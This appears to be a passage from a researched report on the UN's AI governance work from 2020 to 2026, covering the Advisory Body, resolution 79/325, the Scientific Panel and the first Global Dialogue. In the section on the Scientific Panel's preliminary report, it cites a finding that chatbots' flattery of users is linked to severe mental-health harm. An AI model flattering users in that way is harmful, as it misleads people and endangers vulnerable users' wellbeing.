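UN staff may have taken the wording from a recommendation by the champions, which would mean that the roundtable shaped the proposal directly. It seems at least as likely that the Institute, writing later, borrowed the UN's summary to describe what the champions had asked for, since the summary was public and convenient. In that case, the champions could still have made the recommendation in other words. The Office of the Special Adviser may also have written the original text. It was both a champion and the coordinator of the follow-up, so its staff could have brought the idea to the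 roundtable instead of receiving it there.

The December session and the Roadmap both dealt with human rights, underserved groups and the need to include every country, but similar themes are weaker evidence of influence than similar wording. Guterres could have taken the point about including every country from people who had already complained, in replies to the UN before the roundtable met, that rich countries dominated the debate. The Roadmap does not mention regular benchmarks of AI progress, a more distinctive idea from the session.

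The size of the group makes its influence harder to trace. The United Nations annex lists 47 key constituents for AI, more than twice the planned maximum of 20. The membership was more varied than the nine participants in the UN's earlier note suggest, and included Brazil, Malaysia, Makerere University in Uganda, the Wadhwani Institute for AI in India, OpenAI and Microsoft. UNESCO appears as both a champion and a key constituent, possibly because it became a champion after the work began and its entry from an earlier list was left in.

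Participants could have influenced the Roadmap without leaving any matching text. ICT4Peace understood the roundtables' task as advising on the "status and feasibility" of the Panel's recommendations. If participants told the UN that audits were not yet feasible, their advice may be one reason the Roadmap omits audits. In the architecture group, the Governments of Germany and the United Arab Emirates set out the results of their consultations in a dated paper. A comparable paper from the AI champions, written before 29 May 2020, would show whether the proposal for an advisory body came from them.

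## UN advisory work on AI from 2020 to 2026

Guterres announced plans for an AI advisory body in June 2020 but did not form it, as the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, until October 2023. Its members finished their report within a year. Two of their recommendations led to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which carry on the UN's AI work in 2026.

### The technology envoy and the delay

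The task of coordinating the proposal went to the office of the technology envoy, a post that Guterres had promised to fill in 2021. In an undated letter from 2020, published by APC (the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of digital rights groups), nine organisations complained of "limited overall engagement and consultation" in the envoy's selection. They included the Future of Life Institute, one of the AI champions. A longer paper followed that November, after four consultations over six months. Its supporters wanted the UN to publish the timetable for the appointment and to vet candidates for their knowledge of human rights and internet governance. They also wanted the envoy to monitor partnerships between UN agencies and technology companies, because no UN office was doing so.

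Guterres gave the post to Hochschild in January 2021, who went on leave within days. A year later the office was still led by an officer-in-charge, Maria Francesca Spatolisano, and the UN was advertising for a permanent envoy. In APC's *Civil Society Stakeholders’ Position Paper* (2022), 90 organisations welcomed the advertisement and asked Guterres to publish the names of the applicants and the shortlist. They also wanted shortlisted candidates to declare that they had no commercial conflicts of interest.

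On 10 June 2022 Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian disarmament ambassador, as envoy. Gill had been executive director of the Panel in 2018 and 2019, according to his biography in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, so he knew Recommendation 3C from its drafting.

The advisory body still did not exist in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked Gill to create it. The Institute's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) gave the body the same three purposes, in the same order, as the UN's one-page summary of the Roadmap. This time the Institute cited a UN summary on AI in a footnote, almost certainly the same document. That makes it more likely that the Institute also took the wording of its undated account of the champions' recommendation from the UN, but it does not show who first thought of the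 body.

The members of the Advisory Body later gave both dates, 2020 and October 2023, without explaining the gap. The vacancy in the envoy's post explains at most part of it, because Gill had been in office for 16 months when Guterres formed the body.

### The Advisory Body

Guterres chose 39 members after a public call for nominations and asked them to recommend how countries should govern AI together. They had no power to make rules. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google's parent company, Alphabet.

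The members came from most of the groups Guterres had promised seats to in the Roadmap. They included officials from Brazil, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, and the head of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation. All of them served in a personal capacity, like the members of the Panel in 2018. Guterres therefore did not have to choose a few governments to speak for 193, and no government had to defend the recommendations afterwards.

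The UN's own agencies were the main group missing from the 39 members. Gill was the only UN official, and neither ITU nor UNESCO had a seat. The membership was more regionally balanced than the leadership of Roundtable 3C, with members based in Senegal, South Africa, Kenya, Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago.

Several members of the Advisory Body had ties to organisations involved in the roundtable. Jaan Tallinn, listed as a co-founder of a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Yi Zeng had led work on AI ethics at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Mira Murati of OpenAI worked for companies that had been key constituents. The UN's membership list does not show whether any of them took part in the roundtable, and organisations this prominent in AI would probably have had people on the Advisory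 Body even without it.

### The report of September 2024

The Advisory Body published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024 as a "majority consensus", which left members free to disagree with individual points. The members examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. This finding quantified the complaint about representation that Guterres had made in the Roadmap.

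The members wrote in the United Nations report that accountability was "often notable for its absence", including when organisations deploy systems whose decisions they cannot explain. Recommendation 3C had linked the lack of accountability to unexplainable decisions five years earlier. The members also found that the organisations writing technical standards had no agreed definitions of fairness, safety or transparency, which was a basic obstacle to the audits and certification schemes the Panel had wanted.

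They made seven recommendations, which had fared very differently by 2026.

| Recommendation | Purpose | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Yearly reports on what AI can do, its opportunities and its risks | Created in 2025 |
| Policy dialogue | Meetings of governments and others twice a year | Created in 2025, but meets once a year |
| AI standards exchange | A register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI, and a search for gaps | Not part of resolution 79/325 |
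| Capacity development network | Links between training centres that share expertise, data and computing power | Over 20 states had nominated centres by July |
| Global fund for AI | Money for countries that lack skills, data and computing power | Guterres was preparing proposals in July |
| Global AI data framework | Common principles for the data used to train AI | Not part of resolution 79/325 |
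| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Coordination of the other six | The envoy's office became a wider digital office in January 2025 |

The standards exchange came closest of the seven to the audits the Panel had demanded, but its members would have collected and debated standards without examining any AI system. Guterres had similarly proposed in 2020 that the advisory body exchange views on compliance.

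### The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325

Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, days after the report appeared. The Compact is a political agreement that is not legally binding, and it commits member states to creating a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI.

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) traces this sequence back to *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres's 2021 report on the future of the UN. The Advisory Body's members start a year earlier, with the Roadmap. At the opening of the Global Dialogue in July 2026, Gill listed the 2018 Panel first, followed by the Roadmap. The idea of dividing the work between a forum and an expert panel also had other sources. The Future of Life Institute had asked for both in its 2023 submission, and in 2018 France and Canada had announced a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental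 Panel on Climate Change.

States then negotiated the details for almost a year, in talks led by Costa Rica and Spain. The General Assembly adopted the result by consensus as resolution 79/325. Minkara, on a page of the UN's information centre in Washington, dates the adoption to 26 August 2025. The resolution assigned the experts to assess evidence and left policy to the Dialogue, where governments and other participants exchange views but do not negotiate a text.

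According to Camelli and de Mooij, the UN set aside no new money from its regular budget for the Dialogue, which therefore relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff. In a June 2026 briefing to the General Assembly, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and co-chair of the Scientific Panel, asked states to keep paying for the panel's members to meet in person.

### The Scientific Panel

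The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres proposed the 40, but unlike the Advisory Body's members, they needed the General Assembly's approval.

That gave states a chance to object. On 12 February 2026 the United States called for a recorded vote, in which 117 states voted in favour, two voted against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstained (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 members did not vote. According to *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, the American delegation argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate, while Ukraine was concerned about a Russian nominee's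 ties to state institutions. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that a vote had been held.

The American objection matters because most of the leading AI companies are in the United States. The Scientific Panel's members can study published evidence without American help, but a hostile government is unlikely to encourage its companies to share more. In July, Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, answered the argument about the mandate by pointing out that the UN Charter commits members to cooperate on international economic, social and humanitarian problems.

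#### How the members work

The Scientific Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and had to report by July. Bengio and the other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, described the process to the General Assembly on 19 June, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members split into seven working groups on subjects ranging from AI science to child safety. Members could read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. At the end, each member could approve the report or have a disagreement recorded in it, but could not veto it, and no one recorded a disagreement.

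Ressa acknowledged that consensus had a drawback. Contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A cautious report is harder for a government to dismiss, but it may give too little space to dangers that still have little evidence behind them.

#### The preliminary report

The report came out on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes its main warning, that by the time evidence about AI is clear "it may be too late to act on it". Bengio had explained to the Assembly in June that researchers need months or years to study a system's effects and publish their findings, and that companies release systems without waiting for this research.

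*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) highlights the finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also reports that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. Another finding is a documented link between chatbots' tendency to flatter users and severe harm to mental health.

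When Ressa presented the report in Geneva, she gave the example of translation software that had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. She also told the ministers present that most of their countries could not yet test or audit AI systems themselves.

The report contains no policy recommendations. At the June briefing, the Group of 77 had asked for "concrete and actionable" ones, especially for developing countries. India, which belongs to the group, wanted strict adherence to the mandate and no "policy prescription". It also wanted the members to give AI's opportunities as much attention as its risks. Bengio agreed with India about recommendations, saying they would quickly politicise the work. Leaving them out protects the members from governments that dislike their conclusions, but developing countries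 must work out for themselves how to act on the findings.

#### Conflicts of interest

In June, the European Union noted that many members of the Scientific Panel had affiliations with technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes, and asked how the panel dealt with conflicts of interest. Ressa replied that members disclosed their interests continuously and that strict limits applied to who could see documents or attend meetings. She also distinguished legitimate interest in the panel's work from interference in it.

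Tanner and colleagues list an article of 8 July whose five authors argued that the preliminary report did not establish the Scientific Panel's independence. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, had served on the Advisory Body that recommended creating the panel. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

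Such ties don't show that any finding is wrong, and a single member would have struggled to slant a text that 39 others had to approve. Shared ties would be a more serious problem, because the other members might overlook the same bias. Ressa said members were open about these matters "among the panel", which helps outside readers only if the disclosures are also public.

By November, the Scientific Panel had begun publishing thematic briefs. Its co-chairs had mentioned the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules as possible subjects. The panel's first full annual report is due in 2027.

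### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue is open to every member state, as well as companies, academics, engineers and civil society. Its first co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. They spent six months on consultations and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The champions of Roundtable 3C, half of them from the UN system, had also listed capacity first.

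The meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres told the opening session that 193 nations were taking part. The co-chairs later counted delegations from 163 nations, more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, an account by the civil society project CADE. Many of those 163 nations had belonged to none of the seven initiatives in the Advisory Body's survey. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

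Guterres returned to several themes of Recommendation 3C. At the opening, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he called for common methods of evaluating the most advanced systems and for agreement on who is responsible for them. In justice, healthcare and policing, he said, "machines can inform, but humans must decide and answer". This was closer to the Panel's demand for human accountability than anything he had written in the Roadmap. He also proposed that companies pledge to test any system that children can use, under independent oversight, before releasing it. Neither Guterres nor the Dialogue can impose a test on a company, so all of these were appeals.

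The main product was an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, released on 8 September. They found broad support for protecting children and for helping developing countries build and govern AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that they also reported continuing differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". These differences cover most of what governments would have to settle before agreeing on rules. The Center's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country makes the forum legitimate but also makes agreement on substance harder.

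Participants in a closed discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues were similarly divided. Some saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence the rules for AI, while others found the debate abstract. Civil society coalitions published their own assessment, Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), on 27 July. They identified remaining gaps and asked for a more inclusive second Dialogue with a firmer basis in human rights. Three weeks before the report came out, Gill had promised in Geneva that the UN would keep working on inclusion, which he said was "not a one-shot".

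The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must also hold talks among governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities, for a review of the Compact in September 2027. The General Assembly has not yet authorised any session after New York.

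António Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends in December 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of his successor is critical for the UN's work on AI. Guterres proposed and formed the advisory body and nominated the members of the Scientific Panel, and the next Secretary-General may have other priorities.

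Governments also have alternatives. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. That month, ITU also launched an AI for Good Global Commission of about 44 heads of state, UN agency heads and company executives. Its membership is in one respect closer to the Roadmap's 2020 plan than the Advisory Body's was, because it includes representatives of governments, UN entities and companies.

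### UNESCO and the talks on autonomous weapons

UNESCO's member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, when the advisory body was still only a proposal. The Recommendation isn't legally binding. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination recorded in 2020 that several UN officials had urged UNESCO to say that the world needed a stronger legal framework. By July 2026 UNESCO was working with more than 80 countries on laws and institutions, and had begun to consider a new international instrument to protect children. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI, so it excludes autonomous weapons. In Geneva, Guterres repeated his call for a ban on these weapons, but the negotiations take place in the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which was instructed to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026.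 As the Future of Life Institute pointed out in 2023, the talks did not include the 67 UN member states outside the convention.
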